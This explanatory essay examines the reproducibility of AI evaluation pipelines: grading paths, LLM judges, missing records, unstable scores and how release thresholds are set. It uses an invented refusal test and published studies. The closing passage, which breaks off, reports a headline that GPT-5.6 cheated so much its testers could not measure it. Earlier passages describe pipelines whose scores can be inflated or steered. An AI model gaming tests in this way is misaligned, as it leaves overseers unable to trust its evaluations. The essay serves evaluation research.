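# Independent critique of AI evaluation pipelines: reproducibility, baselines and grading paths

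## What an evaluation pipeline is and what an independent critique examines

An evaluation pipeline is everything used to produce an AI model's reported score: the tasks, the wording of the prompts, the software that sends the prompts and collects the answers, the grading of those answers, and the calculation that turns grades into a percentage. Developers rely on these scores when deciding whether to release a model, as do governments and buyers when deciding whether to accept one. In an independent critique, someone who had no part in building the pipeline examines whether it could have produced a trustworthy score.

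In January 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, opened a consultation with *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which says that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". The terminology is also unsettled, and the programmer Simon Willison spent more time working it out than on any other part of a small evaluation tool he published in July 2026. The harness is the software that sends tasks to the model, collects its output and calls the grader. (Some writers also use "harness" for the tools and control loop that let a model act as an agent, but those belong to the system under test.) The grader is whatever scores the output. It can be a matching rule, a suite of software tests, a person or another language model, which in that role is called an LLM judge.

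### One score, from task to report

In this invented example, a laboratory tests a chat model before release. The test suite has 200 harmful requests that the model should refuse. A keyword rule marks obvious refusals as safe by searching each response for phrases such as "I can't help with that". An LLM judge scores every other response for harm from 0 to 1, and the code counts scores below 0.5 as safe. The safe rate is the share of the 200 responses that either route marks as safe. Release requires a safe rate that is at least 95% and no more than one percentage point below the rate in a reference file, which stores the results of an earlier run.

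The keyword rule catches 150 refusals. Of the remaining 50 responses, the judge scores 42 below 0.5. The total is 192 out of 200, or 96.0%, compared with 96.5% in the reference file. Both conditions hold, and the laboratory announces that its model is "96% safe".

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, makes evaluation software called Inspect, in which every evaluation has a dataset, a solver that produces an answer for each item, and a scorer. A reviewer needs to divide the pipeline into smaller steps, because each step between the first request and the announcement can change the reported score, and each should leave a record.

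The record of the task set should include the exact text of all 200 requests, an identifier for each, and a version number for the whole set. If someone drops six ambiguous requests between the reference run and the new one without recording the change, the two percentages no longer describe the same test. *Best Practice* (2026) recommends consistent version labels so that anyone can trace a result to the version that produced it. This guidance for outside evaluators comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies.

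The next component is the prompt, which includes any system message and template around the request, as well as the sampling settings. The best known setting is temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. Even a simple test leaves these choices open. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks, looked at how four public code libraries implement GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of 198 questions. Between them, the libraries used three different templates and default temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. A report therefore has to include the full template, because "we used the standard prompt" doesn't identify which one was used.

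The harness usually reaches the model through a company that hosts it, and the choice of host can affect the results. The International Network warns that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one stores the model's weights at lower precision or cuts off long inputs. The details it recommends recording include the model version, the provider, the protocol settings and the commit hash, which identifies the exact version of the evaluation software. These details are needed even when the temperature is set to zero, because the way a provider batches requests can still change the output.

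The laboratory should keep all of the model's output. UK AISI's *Log Files* describes a log format that includes the task, the model, the generation settings, each item's input, output and score, the aggregate results, and any error. The log also has a status field, which UK AISI tells users to check before they analyse anything.

The way a pipeline handles failed calls deserves more attention than it tends to get. When Epoch AI compared providers, it retried failed calls up to three times and scored those that still failed as wrong answers. For its public results, it clears the errors before it reports a score, except in pathological cases. Either policy is defensible on a test of knowledge, where a dropped call lowers the model's score. On the refusal test, however, a provider's outage can raise the safe rate, because an empty answer contains no refusal phrase and so goes to the judge,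 which will probably find no harm in it. This is a silent failure, a fault that leaves a plausible number and no error message. Detecting it requires a log that separates "refused" from "never answered".

The grader in the example has at least three grading paths, or routes through the grading code: the keyword rule, the judge, and whatever the code does when the judge's reply is not a number. Readers can't tell from the announced 96% how many responses took each path, so the record has to show the path for each response. For responses that went to the judge, the record should also include the judge's prompt, model version and full reply. The International Network asks evaluators to keep these judge logs alongside the logs of the model under test.

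A threshold is a number at which a result changes category. This small pipeline has three: 0.5 for a single response, 95% for the suite, and the one-point allowance. For each, a reviewer looks for a dated record of why it was chosen and the data behind that choice.

Aggregation turns 200 verdicts into one figure. If the model answers each request once, the figure can be the number of safe answers divided by 200. If the laboratory asks each question five times, it must decide whether "safe" means safe on average, safe in most attempts or safe in all five, which are different claims about the model. The laboratory should keep both the item-level verdicts and the formula available so that readers can apply a different rule.

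The last step before publication is to compare the new score with a baseline, the score from an earlier run. Because the reference file lists a baseline of 96.5%, the one-point rule requires 95.5%, or 191 safe responses, while the 95% rule requires only 190. The minimum for release therefore depends on the stored baseline, and two more unsafe verdicts would have blocked the release. The earlier run thus needs the same records as the new one, including which model and which judge produced it.

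According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, assessments of advanced models increasingly need to disclose the system tested, its tools and harness, the methods used to draw out its capabilities, the resources available, and the checks on the results. That is a fair minimum, but a reader who sees a published score such as "96% safe" should also be able to find the specific run that produced it. The International Network suggests tagging every log as a debugging, development or final run. Without such tags, outsiders can't rule out that the laboratory ran the suite four times and reported the run it preferred.

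### The question the critique asks

Methodological critique examines whether the pipeline could produce a trustworthy number. In the example, if the model had complied with 40 of the 200 requests, the safe rate should have come out near 80%. If the code would have printed something like 96% anyway, the figure gives no information about the model's safety, however safe the model is.

Three related questions are easy to confuse with this one. The first is construct validity, which the International Network defines as "whether an evaluation measures the concept it purports to measure". A test of 200 blunt, single-message requests may be a poor measure of how a model responds to a patient user who splits a dangerous project into harmless-looking steps, and fixing the grading code will not change that. The second is contamination, the possibility that test items, or items in the same format, were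 in the model's training data. A model trained on these 200 requests could score 96% in a faultless pipeline and do much worse on new ones. The third is how good the model is. A sound pipeline can return a score of 60%, and finding a broken judge does not show that the model is dangerous.

The boundaries between these categories are less clear than the definitions suggest. For tests in which a model acts as an agent, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) instead distinguishes outcome validity from task validity. Outcome validity holds when a positive result from the grader means that the agent completed the task. Task validity holds when an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the capability in question. Outcome validity falls within methodological critique. Task validity falls only partly within it, because an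 answer file left in the test environment is a fault in the pipeline, whereas a task that requires the wrong skill is a fault in the idea of the test. A workable rule is that a problem belongs to the methodological review if someone could fix it without changing what the test is about.

### What "independent" can mean

People call a reviewer independent for at least four reasons: she did not help build the pipeline, she has no stake in the result, she did not follow the pipeline's development, or she uses a different model or method from the builders. Any of these can be true without the others.

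Software engineers addressed much of this decades ago. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, which examined how NASA checked the Space Shuttle's software, divides independence into technical, managerial and financial kinds. Technical independence means that the reviewers took no part in development, form their own understanding of the problem and, where practical, use their own tools. Managerial independence means that they choose what to examine and which issues to press. Financial independence means that nobody on the development side controls their budget. The last two kinds concern the reviewers' stake in the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) applies the same concern to AI companies and proposes third-party auditors, public registers of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods for staff who move between auditor and audited company.

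Using language models as reviewers adds a complication that the committee did not face. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade an audit from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, on how much of its "substrate" (model family, tools, guardrails, hosting) the auditor shares with the system under audit, and on who could have altered the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. They justify the substrate grade with a probability calculation. If the builder and the reviewer each miss a given fault with probability *p*, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss it is *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 10%, that is 1% when the misses are uncorrelated, 5.5% when ρ is 0.5, and 10% when ρ is 1, in which case the reviewer catches nothing the builder missed. The formula is plain arithmetic, but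 the value of ρ for any real pair has to be measured.

A colleague from the same laboratory who had no part in building the refusal test has some independence, but she also has a stake in the result because her employer wants to ship the model. She may share history with the builders too. If she sat in the meeting where somebody proposed 0.5 as the cut-off, she is unlikely to ask where it came from. The National Academies committee thought internal review especially open to errors of omission, because both teams live in the same culture, and it noted the peer pressure against reporting bad news promptly. The committee would barely call a review independent when the reviewer and the builder answer to the same manager. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, she gets a 1 for control. She gets a 3 for substrate on any check she redoes by hand, because a person shares no components with a model. Unlike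 an outsider, she already knows the system and can report in an afternoon.

A new session of the model that wrote the grading code has no memory of the earlier conversation, so it does better than the colleague on shared history, provided that nobody pastes in a summary and the code comments contain no defense of the builder's choices. There is some evidence on whether this lack of context improves reviews. But the session runs on the same trained network that wrote the code, and whatever led the network to write a careless fallback may also lead it to accept that fallback in review. Ghanem and Al-Bander require a different model version for even a grade of 1 on substrate, so the session gets 0. It has no salary to protect, but the person who opened it chose its instructions and can close it if they dislike the answer. If that person built the pipeline, the session also gets 0 on control.

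Taking the lowest grade may be too harsh for everyday reviewing. The rule was designed to guard against an adversary who wants an undeserved clean opinion and will attack whichever side is weakest. A reviewer who shows that line 212 marks empty answers safe has found a fault whatever her independence grade, since anyone can check it. Independence matters most when the reviewer reports that she found nothing.

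### Rerunning, rescoring and replicating

A reviewer who wants to test the 96% directly has three options, and reports often blur them.

Rerunning means executing the same pipeline again on the same requests. The model writes 200 new answers and the grader marks them. This tests whether the records are complete enough to repeat the evaluation and how much the figure varies by chance. A rerun also repeats every systematic mistake. For example, if the code counts empty answers from dropped calls as safe, a second run with the same number of dropped calls will count just as many empty answers as safe.

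Rescoring grades the saved outputs again without rerunning the evaluated model. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* treats this as a separate command, which skips the costly generation step and lets the user substitute another scorer or try several judge models on the same answers. By default the new scores are added beside the old ones. An overwrite option deletes the old scores, but a reviewer would prefer that nobody use it. According to UK AISI's *inspect score*, the command takes its model endpoint and other settings from the log unless the user overrides them, so an LLM judge still has to grade the answers again. In the example, the 150 keyword verdicts will be identical every time, but the 50 judged ones may change, particularly if the provider has since changed the model behind the same name.

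To replicate the evaluation with new materials, a critic writes another 200 requests to the same specification, perhaps also using new code and a different judge, and checks whether the conclusion holds. The new result need not be exactly 96.0%, because a replication tests the claim that the model refuses harmful requests, while the other two methods test the figure itself. If the conclusion does not hold, the replication alone does not show whether the requests, the grader or the original run was at fault.

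"Reproducible" has a narrower meaning than all this. It means that someone else can obtain the score again, within a stated error, from the recorded materials, so it depends on what the laboratory kept. If the invented laboratory saved the percentage but threw away the 200 responses, nobody can rescore them. Once it retires the model, nobody can rerun the test either, and the only option left is replication on another model.

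## Whether a reported score can be reproduced

Reproducing the invented laboratory's 96% takes much more than the 200 requests and the model's name. *ReproEvalCard* (Pattnayak and Bhatia, 2026) proposes a reporting standard with ten fields, from the model's version to the random seeds. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) also calls for the date of the run and a fingerprint of the software environment. The table below merges the two lists, with some additions, and gives the consequence of losing each record.

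| Record | What it should contain | What its loss prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Task set | Items, version, any subset used | Knowing whether two scores describe the same test |
| Model | Exact version, provider, numerical precision, date of the run | Querying the same model, or even knowing which model earned the score |
| Prompts | Full templates, system message, worked examples | Generating comparable answers |
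| Decoding settings | Temperature and other sampling controls, length limit, stop sequences | Telling a wrong answer from one that the settings cut short |
| Tools and environment | Version of the agent's control loop, tool list, step limit, fingerprint of the software image | Repeating an agent's run, or ruling out the environment as the cause of a difference |
| Raw outputs and traces | Every response, tool call, retrieved document and error | Rescoring, or checking any single verdict |
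| Grader | Code version, or the judge's model version, prompt, settings and replies | Separating a change in the model from a change in the grader |
| Aggregation rule | Formula, denominator, treatment of invalid answers | Recalculating the percentage from the item verdicts |
| Randomness | Seeds where they exist, number of runs, result of each run | Telling a real difference from chance |

A seed is the number that starts a random number generator, so the same seed gives the same sequence of random choices. Some commercial services don't let users set one, so readers have to use the number of runs and the spread of their results to judge whether a score can be reproduced.

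Raw outputs are the first record to save, because a reviewer who lacks them can regenerate them only if the provider still offers the model. A reviewer who has the outputs but lacks the judge's prompt can write a new prompt and rescore them.

The date of a run matters because providers can change the model behind a name. Two papers that used "gpt-4o" nine months apart may have tested different models, and a date at least lets a reader check the provider's change notes. Software environments have a similar problem, because the owner of a tag such as "latest" can move it to a different package. A digest avoids this because it is computed from the package's contents and changes whenever they do.

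SimpleAudit, a safety-auditing tool featured in *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), records nearly everything on the full list. For each run it stores the identities of the target, auditor and judge models, the provider and sampling settings, the limit on conversation turns, the versioned scenarios, the rubric, the transcript, the verdict and the score. According to the paper, these records are enough to regenerate every result it reports from the raw data. This claim covers only recalculation, and rerunning the audit could still give a different score.

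### How often the records are missing

Pattnayak and Bhatia checked whether 55 papers from 2022 to 2025 published eight artefacts: the prompts that produced the answers, the judge's prompt, the judge's specification, the document collection, the tool definitions, the intermediate traces, the evaluation protocol and the randomness controls. The papers evaluate systems with several stages, such as prompt chains, tool-using agents, and retrieval systems that look up documents before answering. The audit rated each artefact as present, partial or missing, and counted doubtful cases as missing.

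Randomness controls were missing from 75% of the papers, execution traces from 61%, the judge's prompt from 37% and the judge's configuration from 27%. On average, a paper supplied 3.2 of the eight artefacts. Retrieval papers averaged 3.7, agent papers 2.8 and prompt-chain papers 2.5.

Two coders reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The main text presents this figure as applying to the whole audit, but according to the appendix, only 20 of the 55 papers were double-coded. The appendix lists kappa values for seven categories, which average 0.80, not 0.78. Execution traces aren't among those categories, so no agreement is reported for the 61% figure. That figure also doesn't correspond to a whole number of papers, since 33 out of 55 is 60% and 34 is 62%.

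The reconstruction test has a more serious discrepancy. For the same 20 papers, Pattnayak and Bhatia asked whether a reader could rebuild the evaluation from the paper and its appendix, without visiting any code repository. To count as a success, a paper had to fully specify the model configuration, prompts, decoding parameters, retrieval state and evaluation protocol. The text reports 2 successes out of 20 and cites a table in support. But in that table, none of the 20 papers has a complete model specification, complete decoding parameters or a complete generation prompt, so by the stated criterion the count should be 0. Pattnayak and Bhatia may have relaxed the criterion for two papers, or one of the figures may be a mistake. The safe reading is "at most 2 of 20".

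None of the 20 has a complete generation prompt, although the main audit found generation prompts in 64% to 72% of papers, depending on the type of system. The results probably differ partly because the main audit gave credit for material in linked repositories. If so, many authors publish their prompts, but a reader has to find the right file in the right version of the code.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi looked at the papers that introduce benchmarks. They had found two reports whose scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. They spent an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code and still didn't know which report to cite. The reports had used different scaffolds (the control loop around the model), and the maintainers of the official scaffold had changed its version tag in the meantime.

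They then scored twelve well-known benchmark papers on five fields: benchmark identity, the harness (including the scaffold, tools and environment), inference settings, cost, and a breakdown of failures. Full disclosure earned 1, partial disclosure 0.5 and no disclosure 0. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, while the four on classical benchmarks, where a model answers a fixed set of questions, averaged 0.66. None of the agent papers identified its environment by a digest.

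Those averages include cost and failure breakdowns, which are useful but not needed to obtain a score again. Without them, the agent papers average 0.52 and the classical ones 0.75, so both groups score higher but a gap remains. According to Moghadasi and Ghaderi's table, removing the harness field, which doesn't apply to the classical benchmarks, lowers the agent papers' original average slightly, to 0.36, although they suggest that including the field is what lowers it. One auditor scored everything in a single pass, and with only twelve papers, a few judgement calls could change either average. A low mark shows only that a paper left out information, and the experiment itself may have been careful.

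### Attempts to rerun published studies

Counting missing records doesn't show what would happen in a rerun. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) reports attempts to rerun studies from two 2024 software engineering conferences.

One reproducibility study began with 85 papers that ran experiments on language models, 69 of which used OpenAI's models. Of those 69, only 18 seemed at first inspection to come with complete, runnable code and data, and 13 of the 18 turned out to be unusable. The team reran the remaining five, partly reproduced two and failed to reproduce three. The finding that none fully reproduced therefore applies only to those five. The other 64 were dropped earlier, mostly because their materials were missing or broken, and nobody knows whether their results could have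 been reproduced.

For each of the five studies, the team repeated some of the experiments up to 30 times, or until the bill reached $500. They then estimated the range containing the middle 95% of results and checked whether the published value fell inside it. The table gives one example from each study.

| Task | Measure | Published value | Middle 95% of reruns | Overall verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
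| Translating code | Successful translations from Python | 79.9% | 45.6–55.3% | Not reproduced |
| Summarising code | Score of the new method on PHP | 19.99 | 16.62–17.01 | Not reproduced |
| Writing search patterns | Patterns equivalent to the reference, first attempt | 11.8 | 7.5–9.2 | Not reproduced |
| Finding vulnerabilities | Precision in one configuration | 75.2% | 53.1–81.5% | Partly reproduced |
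| Parsing log files | Edit-distance score on one dataset | 0.953 | 0.952–0.953 | Partly reproduced |

This criterion is lenient towards noisy results. In the vulnerability study, precision in that one configuration ranged from 50% to 82% across the 30 runs, so almost any plausible published value would have passed. The log parser's results hardly varied, yet one of its published values failed because it was 0.857 and the reruns gave 0.862. Most readers would call the log parser's result more reproducible. Angermeir and colleagues advise taking the vulnerability study's success "with a grain of salt".

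The code summarisation case is the most worrying because a conclusion changed along with the numbers. The original study reported that its prompting method improved on a simpler baseline. In the reruns, the method kept a slight lead for Java but did worse than the baseline for Python and PHP.

The translation study named its model only as GPT-4, so the team reproducing it had to pick a dated version. The fall from 80% to around 50% could come from that choice, a later change to the model, the rebuilt software environment or a fault in the original work, and nobody can say how much each contributed. If the study had recorded the exact version, the team could have ruled out at least one of these explanations or reported that the model no longer existed.

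Most of the obstacles to reproduction were ordinary. Of the 18 studies that had looked promising, six had incomplete materials, six had problems with the versions of supporting software, five had errors in the code and five relied on models that OpenAI had since retired. Only the last problem is specific to commercial models. Of all 85 papers, only 29 gave the temperature setting, and eight identified the model only by a phrase such as "ChatGPT" or "LLM". About half of the papers that had received a "reusable" badge from the conferences for their materials no longer met its requirements a year later.

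### Whether the missing details would have changed the score

An unrecorded setting may not affect the score. Pattnayak and Bhatia acknowledge that they did not test whether the missing artefacts affect results, and the reruns changed too many things at once to show whether they do. An experiment that changes one setting and holds the rest fixed would settle the question.

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, did this where they could for eight cybersecurity benchmarks and ten models. They write the score of model *m* as *A*(*E*(*I*(*m*, *P*(*D*)))), where *P* turns the dataset *D* into prompts, *I* produces the model's answers, *E* extracts and scores them, and *A* aggregates the results. Rescoring saved outputs isolates the exact effect of changing *E* or *A*, but changing *D*, *P* or *I* requires new answers from the model.

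Their audit first confirms how thin the documentation is. For eight benchmarks with nine configuration settings each, 44 of the 72 settings cannot be reproduced from the documentation alone. It then shows what some of the settings can do:

- RedSage-Bench stops the model at the first line break. One model, Qwen3.6, writes a passage of reasoning before it answers, so the rule cut it off before it had answered anything. Removing the rule, allowing enough room for the reasoning and stripping that passage before scoring raised its score by 85.9 percentage points.
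- SecEval limits answers to five tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces one at a time. The service that hosted GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16, so every request failed. The grader then searched the error messages for answer letters and found a few, which gave the model 0.3%. With a limit of 16 it scored 81.4%.
- The paper on CyberMetric specifies a temperature of 1.0, but the released script in effect always picks the likeliest next token. For one model specialised in security, the two settings gave scores 40 points apart and changed the verdict on 274 of 500 questions.

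In the CyberMetric case, the setting was documented incorrectly. A reader who followed the paper would have obtained a different score from one who ran the code, and each would have had good reason to think their score was the official one. The authors therefore want settings fixed in executable code as well as described in text.

These are the extreme cases, and each comes from a single model on a single benchmark. Typical effects were often much smaller. Using different rules to extract the answer from the same output changed one model's score by 79.7 points, but the median change across the eight affected models was 1.3. Reading the model's probabilities for the answer options instead of its written answer made a difference of up to 40.9 points, with a median of 2.8. Some faults had consistently large effects, such as a placeholder in the CyberMetric prompt that left four models a median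 of 81.3 points behind their peers. A missing detail therefore usually changes a score a little and occasionally ruins it, and readers can't tell which has happened from the percentage alone.

The team also ran all eight benchmarks through one harness with standardised settings and compared the model rankings before and after. Nine of the ten models moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark. On MMLU-CS, a set of 100 questions, the old and new rankings had a Spearman correlation of −0.47. (This measure is 1 when two rankings are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are reversed.) On six of the benchmarks, the correlation was between 0.42 and 0.73. The nine-of-ten figure slightly overstates the effect, because each model had eight chances to move. The new harness also changed several settings together, including a switch to an LLM judge for extracting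 answers, so the comparison shows that the rankings depend on the pipeline as a whole but not which setting moved a given model.

*SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) varied only settings with a precedent in existing benchmarks, evaluation software or research practice. It therefore bears on a possible objection that most of the problems above are bugs, and that results might agree well enough once competent evaluators noticed a score of 0.3% and fixed the token limit. The study tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on five benchmarks covering truthfulness, social bias, hate speech and excessive refusal. It changed the prompt template, decoding settings, number of worked examples in the prompt, and whether the score came from the model's text or from the probabilities it gave to fixed answers. This produced 612 combinations of model, benchmark and settings.

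Their measure of instability for a pair of models is

ρ = min(*N*₊, *N*₋) / |*C*|

where *N*₊ is the number of configurations in which the first model scores higher, *N*₋ the number in which the second does, and |*C*| the total number of configurations. If model A wins in 36 of 48 configurations and model B in the other 12, ρ is 0.25. A value of 0 means that no admissible choice of settings reverses a strict win, and the maximum is 0.5.

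On each of the five benchmarks, at least one pair of models changed places in the ranking. On XSTest, which measures whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, all six possible orderings of the three models appeared. When Li and colleagues excluded the two least standard options, a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning and a higher temperature, five of the six orderings still appeared. An evaluator who wanted a particular model to win could nearly always have found settings that produced that result and that a reviewer would accept without comment.

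This standard makes a reversal easy to obtain, since a single configuration out of 48 is enough and a lead of one question counts as a win. Models of similar quality will change places under any reasonable variation. The three models were also small and compressed to run on consumer hardware, and the authors say they haven't measured the reproducibility of language model evaluation in general. Their result supports the narrower point that a finding such as "A is safer than B" can depend on settings that many benchmark papers leave out.

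A side experiment shows the same problem without any choice of winner. Li and colleagues ran one model through three widely used evaluation packages, including UK AISI's Inspect, with the same nominal settings: 300 questions, no worked examples, the most likely token at every step, and seed 42. The scores differed by up to 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ, a test of social bias. The packages measured different things under the same task name. For example, one compared the probabilities of complete answers, and another compared the probabilities of the letters A to D. Even if a methods section listed all those settings, a reader who used a different package could get a score about 20 points away from the reported one.

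### Complete records and unstable readings

Good records make a rerun possible, but they don't fix its result. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, kept records that few evaluators could match and still couldn't get the same readings twice. They wanted to use a language model to estimate, from partly written solutions to arithmetic problems, whether each solution would turn out correct. Before relying on the model they tested its stability, with a procedure and pass marks that they had mostly fixed in advance. The study never got beyond these tests. (The rankings in what follows are a model's orderings of candidate solutions. They are not rankings of AI models.)

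In the first campaign, the model gave each of four candidate solutions a probability of being correct, and the researchers repeated a tenth of the questions in the same session. All 3,312 requests returned valid responses. The probabilities hardly changed, with a median shift of 0.0067, well within the permitted 0.03. But the median Spearman correlation between the first and second rankings was 0.400, below the 0.90 the researchers had required.

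The two results are compatible because the four candidates barely differed. In about 84% of the tasks they were either all right or all wrong, and the median of the smallest gaps between neighbouring candidates was about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Even a tiny disturbance reorders candidates that close together. More data wouldn't have fixed the test, since none of 500 attempts reached the pass mark in a simulation with up to 748,000 calls. Zhu and Zhang made the mistake of setting that mark before measuring how far apart the candidates were, which is part of the larger problem of how evaluators choose thresholds.

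For the second campaign, they used an LLM judge that ranked ten candidates at a time. They sent 100 requests, waited at least 24 hours, and sent them again to the same model name, using hashes to prove that every byte was identical. The judge returned the same full ranking in 78 cases, below the pass mark of 99. The top candidate stayed the same in 95 cases, and 4,436 of the 4,500 candidate pairs (98.6%) kept their order, so a researcher who picked the measure afterwards could have described the same data as nearly stable.

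Repeating requests on different days produced almost no more disagreement than repeating them within a day. Zhu and Zhang measured 80.5% agreement within a day and 80.0% between days, which is evidence against their initial suspicion that overnight changes to the model caused the instability. The instability was about the same size across four providers, with median agreement between 74% and 88%.

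These results are consistent with how providers batch requests. The number of requests processed together slightly changes the rounding in the model's arithmetic, which can change the outcome of a near-tie. The researchers also ran a model on their own server, using software designed to make the arithmetic independent of batch size. The software reduced disagreement when the server was lightly loaded, but under heavy load disagreement rose 8.4-fold, back to the level of the commercial services.

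None of this was visible in the logs. The model name, status codes and every other recorded field stayed the same during the overnight test, and the field that should identify the provider's system configuration was empty on both days. A reviewer who checked only that the requests matched and the calls succeeded would have passed the evaluation.

The task that produced the 22% disagreement was full of near-ties and required an exact match of ten positions, so the figure doesn't estimate how often LLM judges in general give a different judgment on a second reading. In the hypothetical refusal test, a judge that scores a response 0.02 for harm will almost certainly keep it below the 0.5 cut-off the second time. Only responses scored near 0.5 are at risk of crossing the cut-off, but with a margin as narrow as the laboratory's, even a few of them would matter.

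Hardware can have a similar effect when researchers run models themselves. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), which audited image-and-text safety benchmarks, included a written prediction that scores from two graphics processors would agree within 0.05 in at least 95% of cases. The scores agreed that closely in 37% to 41% of cases. The record for a locally run model should therefore include the processor type as well as the model version.

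Unstable measurements also make published rankings less reliable, though some positions are affected more than others. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, repeatedly sent identical requests to eight open models, asking them to infer the structure of a prompt, and ranked them by how consistently they answered. He then drew new random samples from his prompts to test whether the ranking would change. The two least consistent models kept their places in 99% and 86% of the samples. The top two kept theirs in only 68%, and the middle four in 27% to 48%. Readers could therefore rely on such a ranking to identify the least consistent model, but would be less certain which was the most consistent.

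The remedy is to measure the variation before relying on the score. Zhu and Zhang estimate that a pilot with about 2% of their calls would have exposed both failures in advance. The refusal test would take even less work to check. Grading the 50 judged responses ten more times takes 500 calls to the judge and shows how often the total drops below the 191 safe responses required for release. This measures only the variation that comes from the judge. To include the model's variation, the laboratory would have to rerun the whole suite several times and publish every result.

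## How thresholds are chosen and whether anyone can re-derive them

The refusal test passed with one safe response to spare, a margin that depends on thresholds someone at the laboratory chose. Anyone with complete records can recompute the 96%, but the records may not include the reason for setting the judge's limit at 0.5 rather than 0.4.

Evaluations use four kinds of threshold. A response cut-off determines whether one answer passes, as 0.5 does in the refusal test. A release gate is the score the whole suite must reach, such as 95%. A capability threshold, usually described in words, is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards. Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic science background develop chemical, biological, radiological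 or nuclear weapons. A statistical cut-off sets how strong the evidence for a claim must be, such as a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero.

Capability thresholds are common in AI companies' safety policies. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, counted twelve companies with published safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Every policy in METR's original 2024 survey used such thresholds.

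Other people can't reproduce a threshold if whoever set it publishes the number without the data, rule or date behind it. The data might be responses that people have labelled harmful or harmless. The rule turns those labels into a number, and the date shows whether the rule existed before the results.

A conventional threshold can be arbitrary and still be reproducible. There is no deep reason to use a 95% confidence level, but if a researcher declares it, a reader who prefers 99% can recalculate. A developer might also pick a threshold after seeing the results and then publish the data and rule in full. Other people could re-derive that threshold exactly, but it would be weak evidence because the developer could have searched for a rule that gave the answer it wanted. Readers can allow for this if the developer discloses that it saw the results first.

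### Two calculations for the refusal test

The release gate is the easier threshold to check. If the 200 requests are a random sample of the harmful requests that the model will receive, the standard error of a 95% safe rate is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 200) ≈ 0.015

or about 1.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, from 92% to 98%, so the gate can't reliably separate a model whose true safe rate is 93% from one at 97%. The 93% model would pass the 95% rule about one time in six, and the 97% model would fail it about one time in 25.

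The laboratory would need about 1,800 requests to get an interval of one point either way. If it has only 200, it could raise the gate instead. To be 95% confident that the true rate is above 95%, it would need at least 196 safe responses, and its model produced 192. Readers of the "96% safe" announcement can't tell whether the laboratory is claiming that it measured at least 95% or that the true rate is very probably above 95%.

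The one-point allowance is harder to defend. If two runs each used 200 fresh requests, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 1.9 points, so chance alone would often produce a one-point drop. Reusing the same requests may reduce this error, but the laboratory can calculate the reduction only if it kept the earlier run's verdict on each request.

Checking the response cut-off requires a sweep, or recalculating the result at a series of cut-offs. Suppose 12 of the 50 judged responses have scores between 0.4 and 0.6, seven below 0.5 and five above. Moving the cut-off from 0.4 to 0.6 then changes the safe rate by 6 points. The sweep uses saved scores, so no responses need to be scored again. The last two columns of the table come from a separate set of 300 invented responses, of which people labelled 100 harmful and 200 harmless.

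| Judge cut-off | Safe responses | Safe rate | 95% rule | Harmful responses missed (of 100) | Harmless responses flagged (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 185 | 92.5% | Fail | 2 | 19 |
| 0.45 | 188 | 94.0% | Fail | 4 | 13 |
| 0.50 | 192 | 96.0% | Pass | 9 | 6 |
| 0.55 | 195 | 97.5% | Pass | 14 | 5 |
| 0.60 | 197 | 98.5% | Pass | 21 | 3 |

The sweep shows that the release decision depends on the cut-off, but only the labelled set gives a reason to prefer one value. If the laboratory's rule is to minimise total mistakes, the laboratory should choose 0.50, where the judge makes 15. If the rule is to miss no more than 5% of harmful responses and, within that limit, flag as few harmless ones as possible, it should choose 0.45, where the model fails.

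Which rule is better depends on how much worse a missed harmful response is than a false alarm, and the labels don't measure that. But if the laboratory publishes the labels, the rule and the date, anyone can re-derive its cut-off or say exactly where they disagree. The laboratory should also check the cut-off on a second labelled set that it held back, because the value that looks best on one set does so partly by luck. Four misses in 100, for example, are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 1% to 10%. The laboratory also has to rescore the reference run at the new cut-off, or the one-point comparison will mix two definitions of "safe".

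### A scoring rule that dominated the result

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The 50% threshold is a convention, and METR discloses it. METR used its usual suite of software tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the suite has more than 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

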